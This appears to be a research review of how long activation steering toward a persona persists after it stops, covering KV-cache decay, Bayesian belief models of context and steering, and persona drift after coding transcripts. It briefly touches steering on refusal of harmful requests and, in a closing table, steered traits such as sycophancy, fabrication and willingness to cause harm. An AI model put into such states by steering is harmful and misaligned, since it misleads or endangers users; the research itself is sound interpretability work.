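Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, asked how long a model's hidden states keep a trace of the prompt. The name comes from physics, where a black hole is said to have "no hair" because it retains only a few properties of the matter that formed it. A prompt isn't a push, but the design suits the question, because it compares two runs with different early states and identical later text. The quantity of interest is the offset between them after t tokens of shared text:

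offset(t) = ‖h(prompt B, text, t) − h(prompt A, text, t)‖

Xiang placed pairs of prompts before the same human-written passages. The prompts in each pair differed in one word, in phrasing, in language, or in everything. Xiang averaged the resulting difference over several passages to isolate the part that the prompt caused regardless of the passage. Xiang measured this part in 16-token windows, out to about 1,000 tokens in Pythia models and 2,000 in Qwen.

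The offset shrank roughly as a power of the distance, t^(−a). Beyond the first layers, a was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones. At those rates, when the distance grows 64-fold, for example from 16 tokens to 1,024, a trained model keeps 5 to 10% of the offset and an untrained one keeps 12 to 44%. In the trained models, hidden states varied about as much between passages at all these distances, so the shrinking offset also became harder to distinguish from the effects of the text.

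Training makes a prompt's influence on a model fade faster. Xiang separated later tokens' direct attention to the prompt from their attention to other tokens that had already picked up some of its trace. Training suppressed the indirect path, and in Pythia-160m this had happened by about one billion training tokens. If the same holds for a push, the trace in a trained model should come mostly from direct attention to the edited tokens, and it should weaken as that attention does. Xiang also raised the prompt's attention scores to cancel the dilution, and this stopped the decay in models early in training. That is good evidence that dilution causes at least part of the fading.

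The theorem itself sets an upper limit on the offset, for a prompt of P tokens and a model with L layers:

offset(t) ≤ C · P · (log t)^(L−1) / t

It needs two assumptions. The scores that attention converts into weights must stay within a fixed range, however long the text becomes. The residual stream must also never get close to zero before rescaling, because rescaling would then magnify tiny differences. Xiang checked both assumptions on the sequences in the experiments.

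The limit rests mainly on the attention scores having a bounded range. If they span at most D, the largest weight is at most e^D times the smallest, so no token among n can receive more than e^D/n of the attention. The prompt then receives at most P·e^D/n, which falls in proportion to 1/n. Later tokens also pass on traces of the prompt, but this slows the decline only slightly. If the token at distance i carries a trace of size 1/i, the average over t such tokens is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t)/t, or roughly (log t)/t. Each further layer passes these traces on again and adds at most one more factor of log t.

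The theorem is called conditional because it takes the later text as given. A French prompt may lead the model to answer in French, and the French answer may then keep the model writing French indefinitely. The theorem does not rule this out, and a persona could last in the same way.

The limit is also far too loose for texts of ordinary length, as Xiang acknowledges. It starts to constrain the offset only when t is much larger than P·e^D. For example, with a 20-token prompt and a score range of 10, P·e^D is about 440,000 tokens. With the same range, one token could still take up to 92% of the attention in a 2,000-token text, enough to allow an effect like the one in Shih and colleagues' bookkeeping task. The theorem therefore doesn't predict the measured exponents of 0.55 to 0.7.

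This reasoning does not depend on why the early states differ, so it should also apply to a cache altered by a push, provided that every layer uses ordinary attention. It does not cover models with recurrent layers, such as Qwen3.5-4B.

### What could reconcile these results

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | What differs in the cache | Layers affected | Later text | Result |
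|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitenko, replay | About 1% of tokens, at paragraph breaks | Above layer 20 of 28 | Fixed | 99.1% of later probabilities changed by less than 20% |
| Belitsky and colleagues | One token at the end of the prompt | All | Free | Answers 1.8 to 4 times as long |
| Shih and colleagues, bookkeeping | One token that states a needed bit | Above layer 12 | Fixed up to the next bit | Next bit followed the edit in 80% or 91% of cases |
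| Xiang | The whole prompt | All | Fixed | 5 to 10% of the offset left at 64 times the distance |

Vitenko's preferred explanation for why his edits didn't accumulate is that he steered only a few per cent of the tokens, while Kang and colleagues' result concerns edits at every token. A 20-token push falls in between, and its share of the context shrinks as the text grows. On the equal-attention estimate, the edited tokens in the kettle answer receive 40% of the attention at the release and drop to 1% only after about 2,000 tokens. In Vitenko's replay, the share was about 1% throughout. His near-zero result is therefore a poor guide to the first sentence after a dense push, but a better one to what remains much later.

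The number of edited tokens can't be the whole explanation, since Belitsky and colleagues and Shih and colleagues each edited a single token. Position probably matters as much. Shih and colleagues edited the one token that the next step needed. Belitsky and colleagues edited a token just before the answer, where it could affect how the answer began, and the effect of Loos and Eberle's cache swaps also depended heavily on whether they included the last token of the prompt. Later tokens may need little information from a paragraph break in the middle of a solution. It is unclear which of these cases a persona push resembles. The kettle answer doesn't require the model to retrieve a particular pirate word, but the model may well use the opening of its answer to set the tone of the rest.

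How much of the cache can change depends on where the model is edited. Vitenko's vector reached only about the last quarter of the network, whereas Belitsky and colleagues changed every layer. Persona steering usually falls between the two. For instance, when Llama is steered at layer 16, about half its layers lie above the edit.

Over successive layers, the model may turn the added vector into a state of its own that no longer depends on the vector. Shih and colleagues tested this by adding a vector and then subtracting it deeper in the network. The task-specific effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late, which suggests that the model doesn't make this change quickly. By that depth, unrelated comparison directions had also begun to affect the answer.

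This test measures whether the push persists across layers within one token, not across later tokens. The researchers added and subtracted the vector at the last token of the prompt and scored the next word. A vector that has to stay in the residual stream from layer 8 to layer 18 to produce a Spanish word may or may not leave something useful in the cache for a word fifty tokens later. The test does make it less likely that a short push switches the model into a new mode that then maintains itself internally.

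Strength doesn't explain the pattern well. Vitenko's vector was as long as the stream, yet the cached edits did little. Strong vectors may even be poor at leaving usable traces, because they take the stream far outside its normal range. In two of the word tasks, Shih and colleagues' vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations of a correctly prompted run and one with shuffled examples. At full length they achieved 54% and 82% of the reference effect, but when shortened to the length of that difference they achieved 2% or less. Belitsky and colleagues got the best results in one model with about six times the average difference in values but only 0.3 times the difference in keys.

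After a 20-token persona push ends, the stored states' contribution is likely to be largest in the first sentence or two and to shrink as the answer grows. Its size in those first sentences is unknown. Vitenko's edits were too sparse to show it, Morise probably took the next-token reading at a layer the edit couldn't reach, and Belitsky and colleagues let the text change along with the cache.

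## Why might a model take its own altered text as evidence of who is speaking?

The cached edits from a push lose influence as the answer grows, but the words written during the push stay in the context, and every later prediction depends on them. In a document by a human author, "Arr" and "matey" are good evidence that a pirate is speaking and will continue to. A model that has learned this pattern will give pirate words a higher probability once some have appeared, even if a steering vector produced the first ones.

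*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) includes a small demonstration in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered a question about looking at the stars while playing a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant. The researchers then ran the model over each answer under a prompt that didn't match the role, and tracked its average surprise, which is high when the model gave the actual words a low probability. The surprise started high and fell towards its level under the matching prompt. The researchers tentatively interpret this as the model moving from the Assistant to the role as evidence accumulated. The test is similar to the run with pushed text and clean states. But the model could also have simply been adapting to the vocabulary, since a fourth "ye" is less surprising than the first, whoever is speaking.

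### A mistake about cause and effect

A model makes an error when it treats words it wrote itself as evidence about a hidden speaker. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion and explain it with a game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of these games, which don't include what the expert knew. In the records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

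Now the model has to choose. It picks a box at random, and then predicts a prize with certainty, because in its training data an opened box always had one. The real chance is one half. If θ is the location of the prize and a is the chosen box, the model has computed

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) · P(θ)

when it should have used

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

The "do" marks a choice made without knowing θ, so the choice carries no information about θ and the probabilities should not change.

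When a steering vector pushes a model toward a pirate persona, the hidden fact is who is speaking and the choices are the words. The model might write "Arr, fill yer kettle", as a pirate would. Because the vector caused those words, they shouldn't count as evidence about the speaker. But an ordinary predictor conditions on them as it would on anyone's text, so it takes them as evidence that the speaker is a pirate.

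According to Ortega and colleagues, the model's own choices can't add false information about the hidden fact if earlier observations already settle it. By analogy, pushed text should sway the model less when a system prompt firmly establishes who is speaking. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) reports that retraining on the correct distribution removes the delusion, and that this takes little extra training once the model has learned the structure of the task. Post-training often includes answers the model wrote itself, so chat models may already make this mistake less than purely pre-trained models.

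### An equation for context and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) give a quantitative account in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat the model as if it held a probability for each possible persona, which they call its belief. Text in the context is evidence about the persona, while steering changes the prior, the probability before any evidence.

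The account is easiest to follow in log-odds. If a persona has probability p, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, +2 means a probability of 0.88, and −4 means 0.018. On this scale, Bayes' rule is addition:

log-odds after the text = log-odds before it + ln[P(text | persona) / P(text | not persona)]

Their full equation is

log o(c | x) = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

- o(c | x) is the odds of the target persona c against everything that isn't c, given the context x.
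- N is the number of examples of the persona's behaviour in the context.
- m is the steering strength, and a is the change in log-odds per unit of strength.
- b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples.
- γ is the evidence from the first example.
- α sets how quickly further examples lose value. At α = 0 they all count equally.

The steering term rests on the assumption that the model represents the persona along a direction d and that a linear readout of this direction gives the log-odds. Adding m·d then raises the log-odds by an amount proportional to m, whatever the input, so it acts like a change in the prior. The context term starts from standard Bayesian updating, in which each matching example adds the same amount to the log-odds. Bigelow and colleagues added the exponent because earlier work had found that models gain less from each further example.

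They tested the equation on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona came with 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. The context held between 0 and 128 of these questions, already answered Yes or No as the persona would. The experimenters supplied these answers but placed them in the model's own turns of the chat. They then measured the probability the model gave to the persona's answer to a new question, at 29 steering strengths.

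As the evidence grew, the probability followed a sigmoid curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, and levelling off near 1. Steering towards the persona shifted the curve so that fewer examples were enough, and steering away had the opposite effect. To check the equation, the researchers fitted its four constants with a few neighbouring steering strengths left out, then predicted the results at those strengths. Averaged over the five personas, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B.

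Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes the more likely one:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

These crossover points also matched the data well, with correlations of 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma and 0.91 in Qwen. The 70B model took on the personas after only a few examples, so its crossovers came much earlier.

### What the equation implies for a push that stops

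Bigelow and colleagues didn't study a push that ends. The following extension isn't theirs, and its numbers are invented. It assumes that the steering term vanishes at the release, so that the stored states contribute nothing afterwards, and that each token written in persona adds a fixed amount of evidence e. After k such tokens:

during the push: log-odds = b + a·m + e·k

after the release: log-odds = b + e·k

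Suppose b = −4, the push adds 6, and e = 0.1, which makes the average pirate token about 11% more probable from a pirate than from the Assistant. Before the push, the pirate has a probability of 0.018. The push raises the log-odds to +2, a probability of 0.88, so the model begins to write mostly as a pirate. After 20 tokens, the text has added another 2 to the log-odds. Removing the push subtracts 6, which leaves −2, a probability of 0.12. The next words will probably be plain, and each plain word is evidence against the pirate, so the persona fades.

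If the steering stops after 60 tokens instead, the text has added 6 and the log-odds are +2, a probability of 0.88. The next words will probably sound like a pirate and add more evidence for the pirate persona, which is lock-in. The threshold is 40 tokens, because 0.1 × 40 cancels the initial −4.

The strength of the vector doesn't directly affect the result. A push of +10 would leave the same −2 after 20 tokens if it produced the same text.

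The threshold depends heavily on how fast the evidence grows. Suppose the first 10 pirate tokens still add 1 in total, but the evidence then grows with the square root of the length (α = 0.5):

| Pirate tokens before release | Probability of pirate, equal evidence per token | Probability of pirate, square-root growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 60 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 160 | Nearly 1 | 0.50 |

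The threshold has risen from 40 to 160 tokens, and the 60-token push now usually fades. Bigelow and colleagues found this kind of diminishing growth, but they counted whole questions and answers, so their constants don't convert to tokens.

If the model samples its words at random, runs that have the same probability at the release can end differently. With a probability of 0.12 for the pirate, an exact Bayesian predictor would turn into a pirate in about 12% of runs and go back to plain English in the other 88%. Its average probability for the pirate would stay at 0.12 however long the text became, because the few runs in which the probability rises balance the many in which it falls. The matched unsteered runs would average 0.018. Averaged over runs, the effect of the push would therefore appear to persist steadily, even though the persona had disappeared from most of the individual texts.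 For this reason, an experiment should report how many runs stayed in persona as well as the average. With greedy decoding, by contrast, 40 tokens becomes a nearly sharp boundary.

### Why two speakers can't produce a rebound

With only two possible personas, a pirate and an Assistant, this model never produces a rebound. Pirate text favours the pirate by definition, so it can't leave the pirate's log-odds below −4. An unsteered run starts at −4, and its plain words usually lower the log-odds further. The pushed run's log-odds may fall to the unsteered run's level, but nothing in the model would make them fall below it.

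A rebound requires another explanation of the odd text. Sudden pirate talk in an answer about kettles could be a slip, a quotation, or an interruption by someone else. Suppose there is a third candidate, an assistant who has just slipped and will now be extra careful. Relative to the plain Assistant, it starts with log-odds of −5, and an abrupt burst of pirate talk adds 6, because a slip explains the abruptness well. The true pirate starts at −4 and gains 2. After the release, the weights are:

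- plain Assistant: e^0 = 1, or 26% of the total
- pirate: e^(−2) = 0.14, or 4%
- careful assistant: e^1 = 2.7, or 71%

Suppose the three speakers have pirate projections of 1, 7 and 0.2. The average is then about 0.65, compared with about 1.1 without the pushed text. The push has produced a rebound through the same kind of updating that produces lock-in when there are only two possible speakers.

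The result depends on the careful assistant being less piratical than the ordinary one. If the careful assistant apologised and then wrote normally, its projection would be 1 and the shift would disappear. A theory that allows any third speaker can fit any outcome after the fact, so to be testable it has to specify the alternative in advance. For example, it could predict that a quotation mark before the pirate words will make their effect fade faster. Whether a model can recognise its own text is a separate question, but that ability would also provide an alternative explanation.

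### How well the assumptions hold

A good fit doesn't show that the network computes a posterior, the probability of each persona given the text. Bigelow and colleagues measured the probability of answering Yes or No. A language model computes such probabilities from its scores for the tokens, using a function that is a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) when there are two options. If each unit of steering strength adds the same amount to the difference between the two scores, the probability will follow a sigmoid even if the model infers nothing about personas. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a sigmoid in the steering strength from a theory about the log-odds of tokens.

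The finding that the effects of context and steering add up on the log-odds scale is more informative. An equation with four constants described 725 averages for each model and persona, and it predicted the results at steering strengths left out of the fit. But the fit usually included strengths on both sides of the excluded ones, and many of the averages were on the plateau near 1. Each average also covered 100 different contexts, so individual texts may behave less regularly. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for personas that the models already tended towards, such as an interest in science. At large steering strengths the equation failed and the answers went to chance, even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini.

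An experiment in *ContextEcho* raises doubt about whether the addition carries over to longer answers. After a long coding transcript had shifted Qwen3-32B away from its usual manner, the researchers steered it back along Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis. The projection recovered as the steering strength increased, but the answers were judged slightly worse, by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 3. If context and steering simply added to one quantity that controls behaviour, restoring the projection should have restored the behaviour. However, the researchers tested only one model at one layer and didn't check whether steering had made the answers less fluent.

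The two-way split between a persona and everything else is also a simplification. *Stories in Space* (2026) used probes to track concepts such as happiness as a model processed a story. Steering towards sadness also changed the probe reading for anger. A pirate vector may likewise favour sailors, or rude people in general, and the text it produces would then be evidence for several characters at once.

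Tokens are also not independent pieces of evidence. After "Arr" and "matey", a third pirate word adds little, because anyone who has written the first two will probably write the third. Their order can also matter, although it doesn't change a sum of log-odds. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models played jurors who heard arguments in several rounds. The larger models came moderately close to Bayesian updating. But when weak evidence followed strong evidence, the probability of conviction dropped sharply, even when the prompt asked for Bayesian updating. If personas work the same way, a few bland sentences after the push ends could undo more of its effect than their content justifies.

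Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the prediction that averages stay constant while a model reads its own output. They gave models a series of random outcomes, such as 50 flips of a biased coin, and let them continue it. For a Bayesian predictor the order of the flips is irrelevant, and its own invented flips contain no new information. The average prediction should therefore be the same many flips later. (In probability theory, a quantity with this property is called a martingale.)

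Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 mostly passed the test when they continued for 25 flips, but GPT-4 often failed. Over 100 flips, the predictions drifted more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a task with symptoms and diseases described in words. These are old models, and coin flips have little to do with character, but the results still make it risky to assume that a persona's average probability will hold steady over a long answer.

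Falck and colleagues suggest one reason for such failures. At each step, the model may have a small chance q of ceasing to treat the text as the same task. The chance that this happens at least once in n steps is 1 − (1 − q)^n, which for q = 1% reaches 63% after 100 steps. If the same applies to a push, even a model well established in a pirate persona would have some chance per token of returning to the Assistant persona. Average persistence would then decay roughly exponentially, and the two-speaker calculation would overstate lock-in.

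### What a transcript can do without steering

*ContextEcho* measured how text in the context affects free-form answers. The researchers took about 30,000 characters from a real session with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and placed them before an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" For comparison, they asked the same question after filler text of equal length. A judge model scored from 0 to 3 how closely the answer kept to an assistant's usual manner. Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically opened by saying that it had no personal preferences when the question followed the filler, but after the transcript it might choose Python and praise its instant feedback loop.

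The transcript lowered the score by at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. The change ranged from a drop of 1.00 in Kimi K2.6, which the researchers tested at only one point in the session, to a rise of 0.15 in Command R7B. Answers to factual questions, such as the capital of France, showed no such effect in 21 of 22 models. The transcript mainly changed the models' willingness to express preferences and experiences. Scores hardly moved when the researchers asked models who they were, so this was a change in manner of speaking, and a much smaller one than adopting a pirate persona.

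Some results fit the idea that the model infers a type of speaker from the text. In a larger study of 57 sessions, text from an unrelated session or from the same session in shuffled order had nearly the same effect as the real transcript, so the kind of text mattered more than the particular history.

Other results are harder to square with steadily accumulating evidence. The shift was already there at the first checkpoint and declined slightly over the rest of the session. Most of these tests used a window of fixed length, which limits how much evidence a later checkpoint could add, but a check with the complete earlier text found almost no growth either. In four Claude models, the researchers also looked closely at the beginning of a session:

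| Agent steps so far | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |

The numbers are drops in score, each with an uncertainty of roughly ±0.25 to 0.5. Sonnet 4.6 goes from no visible effect to a large one between steps 5 and 25, much as a sigmoid would. Different priors could explain why the models shift at different points, and a sigmoid that has levelled off could explain why the effect doesn't grow later. But nobody fitted Bigelow and colleagues' equation to these curves, so the match is only loose.

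The researchers could also reverse most of the shift with an "anchor", a short exchange of about 78 tokens that reminded the model that it was an AI without aesthetic preferences and then demonstrated a one-line answer to a programming request. The anchor raised Claude Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91. Exchanges of the same form about note headings, unit conversions or numbered-list summaries raised it to 1.90, 2.00 and 2.16, so any short, tidy exchange could produce part of the gain. Stating the reminder and the format rule twice, without the demonstration, worked as well as the anchor, raising the score to 2.99.

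Much of this effect may come from the model following instructions, since the anchor tells it that it has no preferences and the judge then gives higher scores to answers that disclaim them. Even so, a few dozen explicit tokens outweighed thousands of tokens of coding transcript, which an equation that only counts examples can't capture. The anchor also kept nearly all its effect more than 50 messages later. So a short passage can influence a model's manner for a long time, and a persona that has locked in through the model's own text might still change after one clear sentence from the user.

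The size of the transcript's effect is uncertain because it depends on the judge. Across the 57 sessions, Sonnet 5's score dropped by an average of 0.17 under the main judge, while the other judges' averages included a rise as large as 0.12. The judges agreed more closely on which models shifted more. Among newer models, the main judge's scores dropped by 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6 Astra.

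All 23 models read a transcript that Claude had produced, and *ContextEcho* leaves open how far a model would drift on its own text. A transcript from another model carries that model's habits as well as evidence about the speaker, and sessions from Claude Code shifted Sonnet 5 about twice as much as sessions from OpenAI's Codex did. Text written during a push falls somewhere between a model's own text and another model's, because the model's own weights produced it but the vector may have led to word choices that the model would rarely have made without it.

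## When does the effect outlast the push?

The most direct test would push a model along a persona direction partway through an answer, release it, and then track the projection and the writing. A search of recent preprints found no such study, but the search was not exhaustive. In the closest experiment on a persona direction, the researchers measured the projection after each release only on the user's words. Other researchers tested what the model itself wrote after a release, but they steered politeness, answer format, language or arithmetic.

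### The nearest experiments on personas

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) used the Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues to cap a model's activations, correcting an activation only when its projection onto the axis left a set range. The cap applied while the model wrote its replies but not while it processed the user's messages, so it was lifted at the start of every user message. During the replies, the capped model stayed near the Assistant end of the axis while an uncapped one drifted away. On the user's tokens, the projection was largely the same with and without the cap.

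The measured shift vanished as soon as the model stopped speaking. The paper suggests that the axis represents the user during a user's turn, so a low shift there is weak evidence about the model's own persona. The persona might return when the model next speaks, and the paper suggests that activations stored in the KV cache could carry it over. This experiment can't test that, because the cap was on again whenever the model spoke.

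The result is evidence against one simple form of the stored-state route, in which the altered cache shifts every later token along the axis. The user's tokens could attend to the altered keys and values of the capped replies, but the projection of the user's tokens hardly moved. The edits may have been small, however, since a cap changes nothing when the projection is already in range. A push-and-release experiment should measure the projection on the model's own words.

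*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studied long-running AI agents and removed a persona prompt instead of a vector. In one follow-up, a person had a conversation with the agent in which the persona was prominent, and the researchers then resumed the session without the persona in the system prompt. The agent kept the persona in all 20 sessions, although with so few sessions the true failure rate could be as high as 16%. Agents lost the persona in other sessions without the prompt, so a conversation can sustain a persona only some of the time.

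Once the prompt is removed, the persona most likely persists through the text of the conversation, which supports the text route for a real persona. But a long conversation in character contains far more evidence about the speaker than 20 tokens generated during a push, and it may include explicit statements of who the character is.

### Steering for one to five tokens

*One Token Can Be Enough*, which supplied the earlier example of a refusal that began with "Sorry", tested brief pushes on a larger scale. Its method, Prefix Steering, begins at the final token of the prompt. A one-token push steers only that token. A five-token push also covers the first four tokens of the answer, and the model then continues without further steering. The researchers used four models (Qwen3 1.7B and 14B, and OLMo 3 7B and 32B) and five tasks:

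| Task | Test inputs | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Harmful requests | A refusal or a harmless answer |
| Sentiment | Negative sentences | A clearly positive response |
| Politeness | Impolite messages | A courteous response |
| Boxed answer | Maths problems | A last line with the answer in a typeset box |
| Plain answer | Maths problems | A last line with the answer in plain text |

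The researchers computed each direction as a difference between mean activations at the final prompt token. For the first three tasks, they compared 100 examples with the property and 100 without it. For the maths tasks, they compared the same problems with and without an instruction about the format. They tried nine layers and four strengths, from 0.01 to 10 times the typical activation length, and chose the combination that gave the most control on 50 tuning examples while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's score on a test of general ability. They repeated everything with COAST, which rotates an activation to a set angle from the direction without changing the activation's length.

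Steering only the first one or five tokens often kept much of the control that the researchers got by steering every token, and it reduced the model's general ability less. Steering every token still gave stronger control in some settings. On OLMo 3 7B, the researchers also tried reducing the strength gradually over the answer or adjusting it automatically at each step. Some of these schedules gave more control, but none was consistently better on both control and ability than stopping after a few tokens. An instruction in the system prompt worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on safety and plain answers.

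Politeness and sentiment are the tasks closest to persona, since both concern a manner of speaking. Their results show that an effect can extend past the steered tokens, but not how quickly it fades, because the judge gave only one label to each response of up to 512 tokens. A response that opened with one polite sentence and then turned neutral could still be labeled "polite".

The effect of these pushes was also easier to sustain than the effect of a push towards a pirate persona would be. Chat models are usually polite already, so a push towards politeness moves the model towards its default character, and it can stay polite after the push ends without departing from that default. The researchers didn't test a brief push towards rudeness. They also derived their politeness direction from existing texts labelled polite or impolite, whereas persona directions usually come from the model's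 own answers.

### How one steered token could act like an extra word

The paper offers a partial explanation of why such a short push might have a lasting effect. Suppose a prompt ends with the token t, and someone adds one more token p, such as "politely". A later token can then attend to both. Call their attention weights before normalisation a_t and a_p, and their values v_t and v_p. Steering t without adding p has the same effect on the attention output if the steered token ends up with

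a′ = a_t + a_p

v′ = (a_t·v_t + a_p·v_p) / (a_t + a_p)

The steered token then receives as much attention as the pair did and contributes the same mixture of values. For example, suppose the two tokens have weights of 1 and 3 and values of 0 and 8 along some direction. Together they contribute 1 × 0 + 3 × 8 = 24. To match them, the steered token needs a weight of 1 + 3 = 4 and a value of 24 / 4 = 6.

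The researchers prove that a suitable steering vector exists if some change to the token's hidden state alters its attention weight without altering its value. The vector can then set the value first and adjust the weight separately.

The proof covers a single attention head at one layer, with everything else in the model held fixed. It also matches the output for one query, but each later token has its own query. The match is exact for some other queries too, and for the rest the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from the queries where the match is exact. In OLMo 3 7B, the researchers confirmed that the error rose with this distance and tended to rise when they added more prompt tokens or steered more positions.

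In the behavioural tests, they used ordinary difference-of-means directions instead of these constructed vectors. The two pointed partly the same way in the one setting where they were compared. The argument therefore makes it plausible that one steered token could work like an added instruction, but it doesn't show that this caused the behavioural results.

If the comparison is right, the steered token's influence through the cache should fade roughly as a prompt's trace did in Xiang's measurements. Even a small remaining trace can matter if the model uses it for one particular decision, as in the maths tasks.

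### An effect that appears only after the reasoning

In the two formatting tasks, the push came at the start of a solution, and the judge checked whether the last line had the required form. The researchers kept 400 problems for evaluation and allowed up to 4,096 tokens for each solution. Brief pushes remained effective even though they steered only the first few tokens.

The plain-answer task is the more informative of the two. According to the researchers, the models may already tend to box mathematical answers, so a boxed last line could partly reflect that tendency. For the last line to be plain, the push has to overcome the tendency, perhaps hundreds of tokens after the push has ended.

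The effect could have lasted through the reasoning to the final line in two ways. When the model writes that line, it can attend directly to the steered prompt token, whose altered keys and values are still in the cache. Alternatively, the push may have changed the early text. The model might begin its solution by stating how it will give the answer, or use less mathematical typesetting throughout, and would then match its final line to what it had already written.

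The paper acknowledges that its experiments can't separate these two routes. The formatting tasks seem better suited to detecting an effect of stored states, because the steps of a calculation usually reveal little about how the last line will look, whereas a polite answer is full of polite words. Feeding the same solution, up to the last line, back to the model with clean states would show which explanation is right. If the plain format disappeared, the stored states must have been carrying it.

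### Releasing a forced language and a forced operator

In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) stopped the push and then tested whether the text alone could explain what followed. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Each push added a multiple of a single neuron's vector.

Steering one neuron in Qwen3-4B switched the model's answers from English to Chinese. For example, it answered "What is a computer?" in Chinese. At effective strengths, the switch came with the first generated token on all 12 test prompts, and it happened even when the prompt told the model to answer only in English. Steering a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B changed addition into multiplication, so "3 + 4 =" led to "3 × 4 = 12". For each neuron, Liu also tested ten random neurons from the same layer, matched for the steering strength the model could tolerate. None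 of them produced the switch, and the models still wrote ordinary English or added correctly.

After the release, the language change persisted at rates of 0.83 to 1.0, while the operator change persisted at only 0.08 to 0.33.

The model could have kept writing Chinese because the push had moved it into a second stable internal state, where it stayed after the push ended. Engineers call a system with two stable states bistable. Alternatively, the model could have continued in Chinese because its answer so far was in Chinese.

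To separate these explanations, Liu gave the unsteered model an opening in Chinese. The model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with 0 of 12 when the opening came from the baseline. Chinese text was therefore enough to keep the model writing Chinese, even with no steered state in its cache. Liu describes the persistence as momentum from the context.

Liu also tried a counter-drive, a push in the opposite direction, and reports that it supports the same conclusion, but gives no figures for it. Most of the evidence for that conclusion therefore comes from the forced opening.

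Liu also measured how the model's preference for Chinese over English responded to the strength of the language push at later points in the answer, while the push was still on. When the model wrote freely, the curvature of this response rose with length, approaching a level about 36% above its starting value. When Liu fixed the text to words written without the push, the response did not change with length, so the Chinese that the model had already written was making the push more effective.

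The forced openings fill the two clean-state cells of the two-by-two test described earlier, one with text in the pushed language and one with baseline text. The ordinary release fills a third cell, which pairs pushed-language text with edited states. The fourth cell is missing, and would pair English text with the edited states left by a push towards Chinese. Without it, the experiment shows that the text is sufficient for persistence but doesn't rule out a contribution from the stored states.

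### What so small a sample allows

Twelve prompts are enough to establish that the opening matters. If both openings used the same 12 prompts, 11 changed in one direction and none in the other. Chance would produce a result this lopsided about once in 1,000 experiments. The 95% intervals are far apart, at 65% to 99% for the Chinese opening and 0% to 24% for the baseline one.

These results are not enough to measure a modest contribution from the cache. The text alone produced Chinese 92% of the time, so anything else could add at most 8 percentage points. The rates after an ordinary release ranged from 83% to 100%, so some were below 92% and some above. The cache might have no effect, or it might have a real effect that could not be detected here because the text alone already made Chinese so likely. It could matter more for a persona, where a single sentence written during the push leaves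 more doubt about how the answer should continue.

The contrast between language and arithmetic is less well supported. Liu does not report how long the pushes lasted or how many prompts each release rate is based on. The rates match 1, 4, 10 and 12 successes out of 12. If each rate does come from 12 prompts, the 95% interval is 14% to 61% for the higher arithmetic rate (4 of 12) and 55% to 95% for the lower language rate (10 of 12). The behaviours probably did differ, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

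They also came from different models. Qwen may continue existing text more faithfully than Llama does, or the two neurons may differ in some other way. Testing both behaviours in one model would remove this doubt.

The arithmetic result may also be due as much to when the push ended as to arithmetic itself. The push never took effect within the first six generated tokens at any of 13 strengths, and the product first appeared at the eighth token. If the push ended before the model had written a multiplication sign, the text contained nothing to sustain the change, whereas after "3 × 4 =" the text alone would make 12 the obvious continuation.

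### Which parts of a persona should last?

No experiment has tested the argument in this part. It is an inference from Liu's contrast, and it assumes that the contrast is real.

A model pushed into answering in Chinese can continue in Chinese without any other trace of the push, because every sentence it has written shows which language to use next. A preference for multiplication shows only when the model chooses an operator, so the text between those choices may contain no sign of it.

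The traits that make up a persona differ in the same way:

| Trait | When it shows | Expected result of a short push |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect, such as "ye" and "matey" | In almost every sentence | Persists through the text |
| Formality or rudeness | In almost every sentence | Persists, if the pushed text shows it clearly |
| Sycophancy | When the user offers an opinion or asks for praise | Fades, unless the model has already flattered the user |
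| Making things up | When the model lacks a fact | Fades |
| Willingness to cause harm | When a request gives the opportunity | Fades, unless the pushed text already shows it |
| An invented biography | When someone asks about it | Fades if unstated, persists once stated |

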